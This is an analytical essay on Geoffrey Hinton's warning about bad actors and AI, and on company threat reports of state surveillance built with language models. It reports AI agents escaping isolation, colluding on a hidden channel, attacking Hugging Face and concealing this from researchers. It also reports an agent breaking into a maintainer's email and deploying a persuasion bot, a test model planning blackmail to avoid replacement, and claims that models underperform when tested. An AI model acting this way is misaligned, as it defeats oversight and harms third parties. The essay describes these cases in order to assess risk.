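# Bad actors and advanced AI: Hinton's misuse argument and the evidence on state and authoritarian use

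## What counts as misuse of AI by a bad actor, and how would anyone know?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as translating a letter, recognising a face or writing a computer program. Most people use it for ordinary purposes, but some use it to spy on critics, break into computers or fake public opinion, and armies are building it into weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make today's systems possible, argues that malicious leaders will use far more capable systems for such purposes, and that it is hard to see how to stop them. Whether he is right depends partly on facts about governments that are hard to establish, because people who misuse AI hide what they do and much of the public evidence comes from the companies that sell it.

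### The systems involved

Many of the systems at issue are language models. Developers train a language model to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, to improve its predictions. The trained model can draft a speech, write code or sort ten thousand social media posts by political leaning. Developers usually train it further to refuse harmful requests.

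An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal set by a person, with little human input. It may search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. It also sets its own intermediate aims, or subgoals. For example, an agent given the goal of finding out who writes an anonymous newsletter might, without being told to, adopt the subgoal of comparing the newsletter's style with thousands of public posts.

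How well a developer can detect and stop misuse depends partly on where its model runs. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offer their models as online services, so their staff can investigate suspicious accounts and close them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the developer cannot recall such a model or watch what people do with it, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

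### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse means harm caused by a person directing an AI system towards a harmful end. Suppose a government has an AI system fly its armed drones. A minister orders the drones to fire on a peaceful march, and they do. This is misuse because the system worked correctly and the fault lies in the order.

Now suppose the fleet has a lawful order to guard an ammunition depot. Its image-recognition software mistakes a farmer's tractor for an armoured car, and the drones open fire. Nobody intended this, so it is an accident, caused by a defect in the machine.

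Finally, suppose the government tells the fleet to keep a stretch of sky clear. The system adopts the subgoal of staying in the air, ignores every recall signal and fires on the crew who come to switch it off. Nobody gave it that aim. This is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of everyone who is supposed to direct it. Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", so a fleet that the crew grounded after twenty minutes would not qualify. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the test is whether people have lost the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

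The distinction matters in practice because better testing would have saved the farmer but would not have helped the marchers. It would also have made the fleet more dependable, and therefore more useful to the minister.

Some cases are hard to classify. A colonel planning a coup might order the drones to reject all further commands, including the colonel's own, which begins as misuse and ends as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues allow for this possibility but are very unsure how many people would want to do this or be able to. They also discuss tampering, in which someone secretly alters a system during its development. If an engineer had made the drones obey a private code word, the ministry would think it had lost control of its fleet, when in fact a person was directing it. If the generals launched the fleet knowing how often the software mistook tractors for armoured cars, the shooting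 would still be an accident by the definition above, though a court might well hold them responsible.

### Who is a bad actor?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues, was an early systematic statement of the concern. The paper, which grew out of a workshop at Oxford, divides the dangers into threats to digital, physical and political security, and predicts that AI will make attacks cheaper, more finely targeted and harder to trace. It treats the political dangers as greatest in authoritarian states, where people cannot remove their rulers in free elections and the courts and press cannot check those rulers, but it includes democracies too.

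"Bad actor" is a troublesome phrase, as Brundage and colleagues' definition of malicious use shows. They define it "loosely", as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and they judge harm from the victim's point of view. By this definition, a detective who taps a kidnapper's phone with a judge's warrant is a malicious user, and so is an army defending its own territory. Political usage has the opposite fault, because "bad actor" often just means a rival state. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) opens with a promise to disrupt misuse by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies", naming a type of government before it discusses any conduct.

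A sounder test for misuse, in any country, is what the system did, to whom, and whether a court, a parliament, a free press or the voters could have found out and stopped it. Police who use a model to help read one suspect's phone records on a judge's order are not misusing AI, but police who use it to read a whole nation's records without any order are, even in a democracy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service from which the builder had removed a warrant requirement. The removal of that requirement matters more here than which country the platform was for.

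Applying the rule takes judgement, because a lawful procedure does not excuse a harmful use. Courts can approve everything the police put before them, and a parliament can make persecution legal. But the rule does keep "bad actor" from being treated as a list of countries, which the known cases would not fit. The cases Anthropic describes involve Russian, Chinese and Iranian state interests, but also officials of the United Arab Emirates, an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, an Istanbul technology company, and people working in the interest of opposition movements in Bangladesh and Iran.

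### The evidence and its limits

A threat report is an AI company's published account of misuse that it found and stopped on its own service. These reports are valuable because the company's investigators can read the operators' exact requests and see how the operators rephrased any that the model refused, which outsiders can seldom do.

Company threat reports also cover only some misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that hostile activity seldom stays on one platform, and describes a Chinese operation that relied partly on open-weight models running on local machines. An agency that did all its work that way would never appear in a threat report. A government customer whose use the company permits would presumably not appear either, since these reports deal with breaches of the company's own rules. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic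 says its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. Counting published cases therefore can't show that one country misuses AI more than another.

The effects of misuse are even harder to establish. OpenAI acknowledges that its main evidence on this for the scams it uncovered is what the scammers typed, which it could not verify. People who run covert operations may inflate their figures to impress superiors and clients.

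A company's interests can also shape what it reports. *A tale of two cybers* (2020) used a dataset and three case studies to examine public reports by commercial cybersecurity firms. The firms focused on sophisticated attacks on prominent victims and neglected threats to civil society groups, which cannot pay for expensive protection. The study concludes that such reporting functions "as much as advertising as intelligence". AI companies have different customers and may have different biases, but they also have a stake in what they report. The campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report attacked OpenAI itself and American data centres, which the company presents as a foundation of US technological leadership. OpenAI also put the campaigns in the lowest category of impact and found no sign that they had spread beyond the operators' own activity, a finding that is more credible because it makes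 the threat look smaller.

Leaked and procurement documents can provide evidence even when AI companies publish nothing. Contracts, tenders, manuals and brochures show what an agency wanted or a firm offered to sell, but not whether the system worked or anyone used it. In 2023, for example, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a product from the surveillance vendor S2T, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T. The account's work closely matched the brochure, so the product was more than a sales claim. But the project was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later steps, such as breaking into people's devices, against real targets.

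Journalists and human rights researchers often start with the victims. They can interview former prisoners and examine infected phones to establish that a particular person was harmed. Proving that AI played a part is harder, because the victim rarely sees the software. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Eliminating a Blind Spot* praises the work of Human Rights Watch and the Citizen Lab, a research centre in Toronto, but notes that such groups lack funds and staff, while the security industry has abundant data and other priorities.

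Field reporting is especially valuable for checking the other sources. When a ChatGPT user described a campaign to spread false news of a Chinese dissident's death, OpenAI could compare the claim with a 2023 Voice of America report on the fake obituaries.

Controlled studies, which compare people who use or encounter an AI system with people who do not, are the best way to measure cause and effect. Bengio and colleagues cite one with 1,242 participants, in which talking with an AI system shifted people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for talking with another person. Such experiments cannot show what any government has done. They also leave out much of what makes persuasion difficult in ordinary life, where getting a message in front of people can cost more than writing it and rivals respond. Ethics rules limit how realistic the tests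 can be, and the models are often out of date by the time the results appear.

### Attribution

Attribution means judging who was behind an operation and how certain that judgement is. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) uses an invented case to show how much the term can cover. Someone breaks into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which an intruder in Greece has taken over. The intruder is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, whose head recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service. The friend had mentioned having problems with something at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco.

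Network records may lead investigators to Karen's computer and from there to the one in Greece. They cannot prove that George was sitting at it, since someone else may have stolen his login details. Whether one dinner is enough to hold Russia responsible is as much a legal and political question as a technical one. Lin argues that an investigator may be trying to identify a machine, a person or a responsible party, and that every answer is somewhat uncertain.

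In June 2026, OpenAI described two clusters of accounts as "likely originating from China." The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs to hide their location. That description alone doesn't establish that the Chinese government was responsible. In one cluster, the users also used the vocabulary of Chinese policing. OpenAI concluded that this cluster was probably supporting activities in line with the Communist Party's interests, but it could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. OpenAI did draw a partial link to government for the other cluster, judging that its operators probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients.

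Anthropic rates its confidence in some of its judgements as low, medium or high, and a rating may apply to only part of a claim. In one case it had low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than one of its officers, but it called the operation government-aligned without giving a confidence rating. Investigators share no method or scale for these ratings. Governments often disclose less. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that only some official accusations mention evidence and that few state a level of confidence.

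AI makes attribution easier in some ways and harder in others. Operators reveal identifying details to chatbots. Anthropic reports that Iranian users who had registered through VPNs and foreign phone numbers later named their institutions and roles in conversation. But investigators used to treat technical sophistication as a sign of state involvement, and Anthropic no longer considers it reliable because individuals now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

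### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than it would have without it. Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Researchers can measure it by giving the same task to two groups, one with the AI system and one with, say, only an internet connection. They cannot run that experiment on a secret police bureau, so in real cases they have to estimate how the same operation would have gone without AI.

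Evidence that bad actors use AI does not by itself show that AI makes them more capable. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI described hackers using its models but found no sign that the models had given them novel offensive capabilities. That finding is now dated, because by September 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had directly executed or coordinated the work in most of the hacking operations it described. But a single model may still make little difference to a determined user. When ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against a Japanese politician, the campaign apparently went ahead anyway, as OpenAI learned when the same user came back for help with a progress report.

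The apparent effect of AI also depends on whether one measures activity or outcomes. A language model might let a censorship office read 100,000 posts a day instead of 1,000, but arrests would rise by a similar factor only if reading capacity had been the main limit on them. OpenAI saw something similar in propaganda. Some posts from a single AI-written batch drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and the popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI.

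National or worldwide totals of cyberattacks do not show whether AI contributed to an increase. Recorded attacks rose between 2024 and 2025, and Bengio and colleagues think it very likely that AI contributed to the growth in phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords and other data. They are less sure about most other kinds of attack, because better detection or an unrelated cause could produce the same rise, and it is rarely possible to tell which from incident reports.

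## What does Hinton argue, step by step?

Hinton is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He left Google in May 2023, aged 75, partly to retire and partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He has made his argument about bad actors in interviews and talks, mostly for general audiences, and its emphasis has shifted over three years.

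### The statements, 2023 to 2026

Most of Hinton's argument appeared in the first three days of May 2023. On 1 May *The New York Times* quoted him as saying that it was hard to see how to prevent bad actors from using AI for bad things. An interview with *MIT Technology Review* followed on 2 May. Nguyen's *'Godfather of AI' warns that 'bad actors like Putin or DeSantis' could* quotes the interview's central claim, that "bad actors like Putin or DeSantis" want AI tools for winning wars or manipulating electorates. Putin is the president of Russia, and DeSantis was then governor of Florida. Hinton thought that Putin would not hesitate to build hyper-intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians. He added that anyone who wanted the robots to be good at it would let them work out how to do it rather than "micromanage them".

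*‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’ where artificial intelligence begins* (Taylor, 2023) reports a BBC interview from the same day in which Hinton took the example further. If Putin gave robots the ability to create their own subgoals, Hinton said, they might eventually adopt the subgoal of getting more power. He called this a worst case. Unlike the robots in the *MIT Technology Review* interview, which do what Putin wants, these robots acquire an aim that he never gave them.

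Hinton explained the connection on 3 May at EmTech Digital, a technology conference. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he argued that a system able to set subgoals would quickly make gaining more control one of them, because control helps it achieve its other goals. He also said that making AI beneficial seemed very hard in a world where bad actors wanted robot soldiers.

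By June 2024 Hinton had added surveillance to his list. At the Collision conference in Toronto, he began with surveillance that helps authoritarian states stay in power, then moved on to autonomous weapons, fake election videos, job losses, cybercrime and bioterrorism, and ended with AI taking over. CTV News' *Job losses and killer robots* (2024) reports that he stressed surveillance and weapons as the most urgent, but the ranking is in the reporter's words, not a quotation.

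Hinton (2024), in *Banquet speech*, his address at the Nobel Prize dinner that December, listed the dangers of AI from the most immediate to the most distant. He said authoritarian governments were already using AI for mass surveillance. Weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill might come in the near future, and the loss of control to more intelligent machines was a longer-term threat.

In 2025 Hinton explicitly distinguished misuse from takeover. In a June interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, he called them "two completely different kinds of risk" and said that misuse made up most of the risks and all of the short-term ones (The Singju Post, 2025). He said he talked mainly about takeover because many people doubted that it was real. In October he told the comedian Jon Stewart that misuse was the more urgent danger (The Singju Post, 2025). He then described takeover as AI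 "itself becoming a bad actor", which blurs the distinction again, since the other bad actors he describes are people who give AI systems harmful aims. In a December interview he again called misuse more urgent and said that his mission was to warn about takeover (Zhao, 2025).

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, published eight days after Hinton had briefed US senators. Hinton repeated that Putin could give an AI system a harmful goal, then added that "even if it's not a bad actor", the system might derive subgoals that led it to get rid of people. In 2023 he had worried that someone would sooner or later give AI systems the ability to set subgoals. By 2026 companies were selling agents that did so routinely, and the scenario no longer required a bad actor.

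### The argument as premises

Put in order, these remarks give an argument with four premises:

1. Advanced AI will be powerful for fighting wars and for manipulating electorates.
2. Some leaders want to do these things and will not hold back.
3. Using AI well means giving it the aim and letting it find the means.
4. Nobody can reliably stop such leaders.

So such leaders will field AI systems that pursue their aims. Hinton then takes a further step:

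5. A system that sets its own subgoals tends to seek control.

So even the bad actor may lose control of the system.

The conclusion about leaders does not depend on premise 5. When Bartlett suggested that the risk of robot weapons was that they would malfunction, Hinton disagreed. He thought they would be dangerous even if they did exactly what their builders wanted, because they would make it easier for big countries to invade. Premise 5 also does not depend on bad actors, as Hinton's remark to *The Atlantic* shows. Bad actors add to the danger of takeover by supplying harmful aims and giving everyone else a reason to hurry.

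Premise 3 is less essential to misuse than it looks. A government can use software to pick faces out of a crowd while an officer decides whom to arrest, and that may be misuse with very little delegation. If premise 3 were false, leaders could still do a great deal of harm with AI systems that carried out instructions step by step. But premise 5 would not apply to those systems, because only a system that chooses its own means needs subgoals.

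Premise 4 concerns laws, treaties and safeguards, and Hinton's position on it is somewhat flexible. He expects nobody to stop autonomous weapons from arriving, but he hopes governments will ban them after seeing them used.

### Power in war and in elections

Hinton has a better case for the military part of premise 1 than for the electoral part. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), a podcast interview, he described swarms of drones that coordinate among themselves without a radio link to an operator and act too fast for a person to approve each attack. Such weapons need not be cleverer than people, so the argument did not require the "hyper-intelligent robots" of 2023. He told Bartlett about a drone costing less than £200 that had followed him through the woods at a distance of about two metres. The drone was unarmed, and its ability to follow one person doesn't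 show that such drones could win a war, but it does show how cheap tracking has become.

Hinton says someone could manipulate an election by collecting detailed data on every voter, including their income, and having an AI system write each of them a message they will find convincing, perhaps telling them not to vote. His evidence that this works is thin. He cites Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained voters' data from Facebook, but says nobody properly investigated whether its targeted advertising decided the Brexit referendum. If he is right about that, the case can't show that the technique changes results. He also suspects that DOGE, the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, gathered data on US citizens to manipulate future elections. He called this "just speculation on my part" in the interview with One Decision, and told Bartlett he had no reason for it "other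 than common sense".

He reasons similarly about hacking. He told Bartlett that cyberattacks had increased about twelvefold between 2023 and 2024, probably because language models make phishing easier, but the rise alone does not show that AI caused it. Premise 1 may still be true, but it needs evidence from elsewhere, because Hinton's considerable expertise in how neural networks learn does not establish how much they change elections or crime.

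### Will leaders hold back?

The claim that some leaders want these things is easy to believe. Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, as Nguyen recalls, and Russia was at war with Ukraine when Hinton spoke. The claim that such leaders will not hold back is harder to defend, and Hinton himself has described a case in which they might. Bartlett asked whether a country such as China, Russia or Iran could pay a small group of scientists to design a virus. Hinton thought so, but said its leaders would worry about retaliation and about the virus spreading to their own people.

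This reasoning concerns what a government stands to lose, whereas "He wouldn't hesitate" is a judgement of Putin's character. On this reasoning, rulers hold back when a rival can retaliate in the same way or when the harm could reach their own country. A small country facing invasion by a large one has neither protection, and elections have had little protection either. Hinton told Stewart that countries would not cooperate on resisting AI interference in elections because "they're all doing it to each other", and that the United States had a very long history of it.

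Premise 2 should therefore be the narrower claim that some leaders will not hold back where they expect no serious reprisal. The argument still works, even if there is only one such leader. But the narrower premise depends more on leaders' circumstances than on their wickedness, and it applies to many governments that few people would compare with Putin's.

### Putin, DeSantis and the meaning of "bad actor"

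Hinton named Putin, who was directing the invasion of Ukraine at the time, alongside DeSantis, the elected governor of Florida. He expected Putin to use AI in robots that kill Ukrainians. Nguyen reports no such example for DeSantis, and Hinton declined to comment further when her outlet asked.

The pairing could be a point about conduct, since elected politicians can deceive voters too. Hinton applies the same standard to weapons, listing Britain, the United States and Israel with Russia and China among the countries developing autonomous ones. But unless he cites specific conduct, calling someone a bad actor expresses a political opinion. Hinton is open about his opinions. He told One Decision that Brexit had escaped a proper inquiry "because the wrong side won", and added that listeners could tell where he stood. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*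 (2026) covers an interview in which he attacked the president's understanding of AI. These views may be well founded, but Hinton calling someone a bad actor is not evidence that the person has misused AI.

His two examples of bad aims also need qualifying. Ukraine wants to win the war too, and every candidate for office tries to influence voters. A leader would be a bad actor for attacking another country, or for deceiving voters or frightening them away from the polls. The two men also differ in a way that bears on premise 4. Florida's voters, courts and legislature had ways to find out what their governor was doing and stop it, while Russians had far weaker means of checking their president. Hinton's argument would be no weaker without DeSantis, but it would be much weaker if it left out all elected leaders, because several of the countries he believes to be building autonomous weapons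 are democracies.

### Giving the aim and leaving the means

Premise 3 rests on the idea that a highly capable system is most useful when it finds methods its user would not have thought of. An officer who has to approve every step limits the system to the officer's own speed and ideas. Hinton's clearest example is drone swarms, which he thinks leave no time for humans to decide whom to kill.

Commanders have reasons to resist this. An army's plan works only if each unit does roughly what the others expect. If a commander orders artillery to shell a hill at dawn, a fleet of robot vehicles told only to reach the town beyond it might take the fastest route, over the hill, and drive into its own side's fire. A ruler who worries about a coup has another reason for caution, because a powerful weapon whose actions nobody in the government can predict might threaten the ruler's hold on power.

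Hinton's own favourite example, an AI system with the goal of reducing carbon dioxide, supports the doubters. In the version Ma reports, a moderately intelligent agent concludes that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one works out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Similarly, a general could tell a system to end a siege quickly, and it could destroy the port the general had hoped to capture. On Hinton's account, a more intelligent system might avoid this mistake. But the general has to decide whether to trust the system available now, and Hinton told the Collision audience that people can't say why an AI system made a particular decision.

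People can also delegate some parts of a task and keep others. A commander can choose the target and leave the route to the drone, or approve a list of targets and leave the timing to software. Premise 3 describes the extreme case, where a person supplies only the goal. Hinton offers no evidence that armies or governments prefer to delegate that much.

Hinton does give a reason to think they may drift towards delegation. He told Bartlett that competition between countries, and between companies within a country, keeps speeding up AI development, and that the European Union's rules on AI exempt military uses. If one side's drones choose targets in a second, the other side's commanders may give up some predictability to keep pace. They will also give it up more readily when the mistakes harm somebody else. A propaganda office loses little when one of its automated posts is absurd. An army that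 sends an erratic weapon into a foreign city endangers the people who live there but hardly endangers its own government. The preference for predictability is therefore a check on delegation, but a weak one in some of the cases that worry Hinton most.

### From subgoals to control

Premise 5 starts from the idea that an AI system can derive subgoals from the goal it has. Hinton explained to One Decision that a system with the goal of getting from Britain to North America can derive the subgoal of getting to an airport. Most subgoals are useful for only a few goals, but some are useful for a great many, and Hinton's examples of these are staying in operation and having more control. AI safety researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Hinton often speaks of AI systems "wanting" or "realising" things, but the argument does not require them to be conscious, only to select actions because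 those actions help to achieve a goal.

An AI takeover does not require hostility either. At Collision, Hinton imagined systems that were trying to give people what they had asked for and took control because people were slowing them down.

Stephen Marche, the novelist who moderated the Collision session, objected that the scenario rested on many assumptions. He said the idea that control is the best route to an outcome seemed "like a very human understanding". Hinton's best answer came later, in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. Hinton argued that a system cannot achieve its goal if it ceases to exist, so it will create "the sub-goal of continuing to exist" without anyone having built in a survival instinct. This answers the objection as Marche put it, because a switched-off machine cannot finish its task whether or not it thinks like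 a human.

Marche's objection has a second weakness. Even if the urge to control things is peculiarly human, a language model might acquire it from the human writing it is trained on. Hinton told his EmTech audience that AI could learn from novels and Machiavelli how to manipulate people.

Hinton's answer shows that control is often useful, but it doesn't show that seeking control is usually the best available move. A travel-booking agent would in some sense do its job better if it ran the airline, but taking over an airline is difficult, risky and unnecessary for buying a ticket. The case for seeking control is stronger when the task is large and long, when the attempt is more likely to succeed, and when nothing in the system's training counts against it. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and former colleague of Hinton's, disagrees with him about training. By Hinton's account, LeCun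 believes that people will build AI systems to be obedient and will always stay in control. Hinton calls that view extreme, and says the same of Eliezer Yudkowsky's certainty that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Hinton's own estimate is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes people out, which he describes as a gut feeling.

Aidan Gomez and Nick Frosst, who founded the AI company Cohere and had both worked with Hinton, rejected the doomsday scenario in the week of the Collision talk. CTV News quotes Gomez as expecting it to take a while for AI to exceed human abilities "uniformly", and Frosst as saying that the technology does not present such a scenario. Both have a commercial interest in the answer, which does not make it wrong. Hinton has since moved further from Gomez's view on timing. In June 2025 he guessed that superintelligence was 10 to 20 years off, and *'Sock puppets'*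 (Field, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he told a Toronto audience it was closer than he had ever believed. A system's subgoals may also cause trouble before it is better than people at everything.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Until recently, much of the evidence for premise 5 came from staged tests. In Hinton's usual example, researchers let an AI system read emails revealing that an engineer was having an affair, then told it that the engineer was about to replace it. The system came up with a plan to blackmail the engineer. This shows that a model can plan blackmail in a situation designed to encourage it, but gives very little evidence of how often that would happen otherwise.

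In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Ma reports Hinton's account that the agents had instructions to exploit a software flaw, worked out how to collaborate, and conspired to hide what they had done from the researchers. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers.

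This supports much of premise 5. Nobody told the agents to set up a shared channel or attack an outside company. They took those steps to reach a goal people had given them, and they got through barriers meant to contain them. No bad actor directed them, as one would expect from Hinton's remark to *The Atlantic*.

It does not show agents seeking control in general. Finding out how a test is scored is a narrow aim, close to the task itself. METR's finding about motive also gives no reason to think that the agents wanted lasting power over OpenAI or anyone else. The setting also matters, because the agents were being tested on their skill at breaking into computers. At least 500 of the agents that used the message board did not join the attack, so the tendency was not universal.

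At the Toronto event, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described an incident closer to what Hinton fears, because the obstacle was a person. According to Field, the UK AI Security Institute had given a challenge to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, and the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the project's human maintainer stood in the way, the agent set up a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. Here too the agent was trying to complete a limited task, but it did so by trying to influence someone's judgement, which is how Hinton expects a cleverer system to get past people who could switch it off.

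The July incident suggests that a bad actor could lose control of its AI in a less dramatic way than a robot uprising. Suppose a security ministry rewarded its AI agents for each foreign spy they identified. The agents might learn how the ministry counted spies, and then produce results that met those criteria even when the people they named were innocent. The minister would see excellent figures while innocent people went to prison, and the ministry might take years to notice that it had lost control of its system.

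Premise 5 also affects premise 2. A ruler who believed that a powerful agent might slip out of control would have a selfish reason not to build one, and Hinton is counting on that. He told his EmTech audience that everyone is "in the same boat". He told Stewart that he had met a member of China's Politburo, an engineer by training, who understood the danger of AI takeover very well, and he predicted that China would gladly share any method of preventing it. His prediction rests on one conversation, and a government can fear takeover while using weaker systems against its own citizens. Fear will also restrain rulers only if they can tell which systems are dangerous. Hinton told Stewart that AI systems already perform below their real ability when people test them. If so, a cautious ruler could test a system thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and put it in charge of the army.

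## Are governments using AI to watch and control people?

Hinton was right that authoritarian governments were already using AI for mass surveillance, and elected governments were doing some of the same things. It is harder to tell how well the systems work, how much the newest ones add, and what happens to the people they flag.

### How AI surveillance works

To control people by watching them, a government has to collect data, match it to individuals, score or summarise each person, choose targets, and act against them. A weakness at one step limits all the others. For example, police gain little from filming every face in a square if they can't identify the people, or from a list of ten thousand names if they only have time to investigate fifty.

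Older AI made a great difference to the second step. Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of measurements and compares them with the measurements of known faces, such as those on identity cards. It then gives a similarity score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be to count as a match. A lower threshold finds more wanted people, but it also flags more people who only look like them.

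*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, describes how Chinese police began to combine face recognition with phone trackers and biometric databases in the 2010s. Phone trackers can help police find people whose faces are covered. When people in China protested against extremely strict Covid-19 lockdowns in 2022, police traced even protesters who had covered their faces and never dealt with an officer, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again.

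For the third and fourth steps, older systems gave people scores or put them on lists. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) describes SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme in Afghanistan and Pakistan. It analysed communications metadata, such as who called whom and when, from 55 million people and estimated the probability that each had links to terrorism. An analyst still has to investigate whether such a score reflects a real link.

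Language models can help at every step. They can write the software that gathers the data. They can also read material that older systems handled badly, such as a sarcastic post or a long conversation in another language, and summarize it in a page about one person. Finally, they can help officials act on what they learn.

Anthropic found most of these uses in a single operation that it judged to be aligned with the Chinese government. The operator wanted informants on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army, which the Chinese government regards as terrorist units. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in north-western China. The operator used other tools to extract conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then matched accounts across platforms and drew up profiles noting who was short of money, separated from family or losing faith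 in the cause. The operator also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang. Using those relatives to put pressure on them would work only with the help of China's domestic security services.

The operator spoke no Arabic. Claude wrote the opening messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and acted as an Arabic-speaking expert, checking the deception for mistakes. Claude refused some requests, including one for covert interrogation. The operation was live, and the operator offered people money for information, but Anthropic does not say whether anyone accepted it.

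Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. That fits the cases, most of which involve dissidents and minorities whom the same governments have pursued for decades. But lower costs can change who is at risk. A security service that has to pay an analyst for every file will concentrate on well-known opponents, but if a file costs almost nothing, it can also keep one on a schoolteacher who once signed a petition.

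### Plans and pilots

Many of the published cases concern systems that may never have worked. In October 2025 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user who wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan six platforms, including X, Facebook and TikTok, for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people in that category were travelling. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. OpenAI could not confirm that any agency had used either tool, so both count as planned.

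In the case published in June 2026, a user in one of the Chinese clusters described to OpenAI's ChatGPT a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send officials risk alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

An earlier project had gone further. Hussain reports that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose users had ChatGPT debug code for a tool that would spot human rights demonstrations and report them to the Chinese authorities. The debugging suggests that somebody had already built at least part of the tool. The evidence that Chinese security forces were the customer was the users' own claim.

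In the pilot that Anthropic linked to the surveillance vendor S2T, the operator fed Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and got back each author's location, political leaning and one of six group labels: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural. Claude attached a confidence rating to each finding. The platform also produced briefings in formal Arabic, with proposed replies to unwelcome opinions, which suggests that the intended customers were Gulf governments.

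The operator who looked for informants in Syria also drafted tenders and brochures for surveillance platforms intended for Chinese government bureaus. Like the other proposals and pilots, these documents are evidence of demand for such platforms, but they don't show that the platforms have harmed anyone.

### Systems built for Mali and Iran

In Mali, by contrast, the system is finished. According to Anthropic, one person, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service. It covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who has changed SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or VPNs, infer secret meetings, and check people against the national biometric register. An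 officer who enters a phone number gets a written dossier on it. The builder removed the warrant requirement from this dossier component, which keeps its data indefinitely.

Anthropic describes Claude's role in the dossiers inconsistently. In one passage the consultant directs Claude to generate them, while in another Claude only designs the software. The finished platform runs on language models installed on local machines, so a local model presumably writes the dossiers now, and banning the consultant's account did not shut the platform down.

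The case is strong evidence that AI can help with the engineering, because one person with a subscription did work that would normally take a team. But the consultant also needed access to three phone networks, which only the state could provide. It is less clear how the agency has used the system. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, but Anthropic does not connect any of those cases with Lakana 360.

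Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units in Iran that it linked, with high confidence, to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. A unit in Qom used Claude to build a Firefox browser extension disguised as a tool for showing prayer times. The unit released the extension, and one of its members used it to harvest people's identities in bulk from social networks. The unit also built tools to unmask users of messaging apps and trace a phone number to its owner, and a fake web page to collect national identity numbers.

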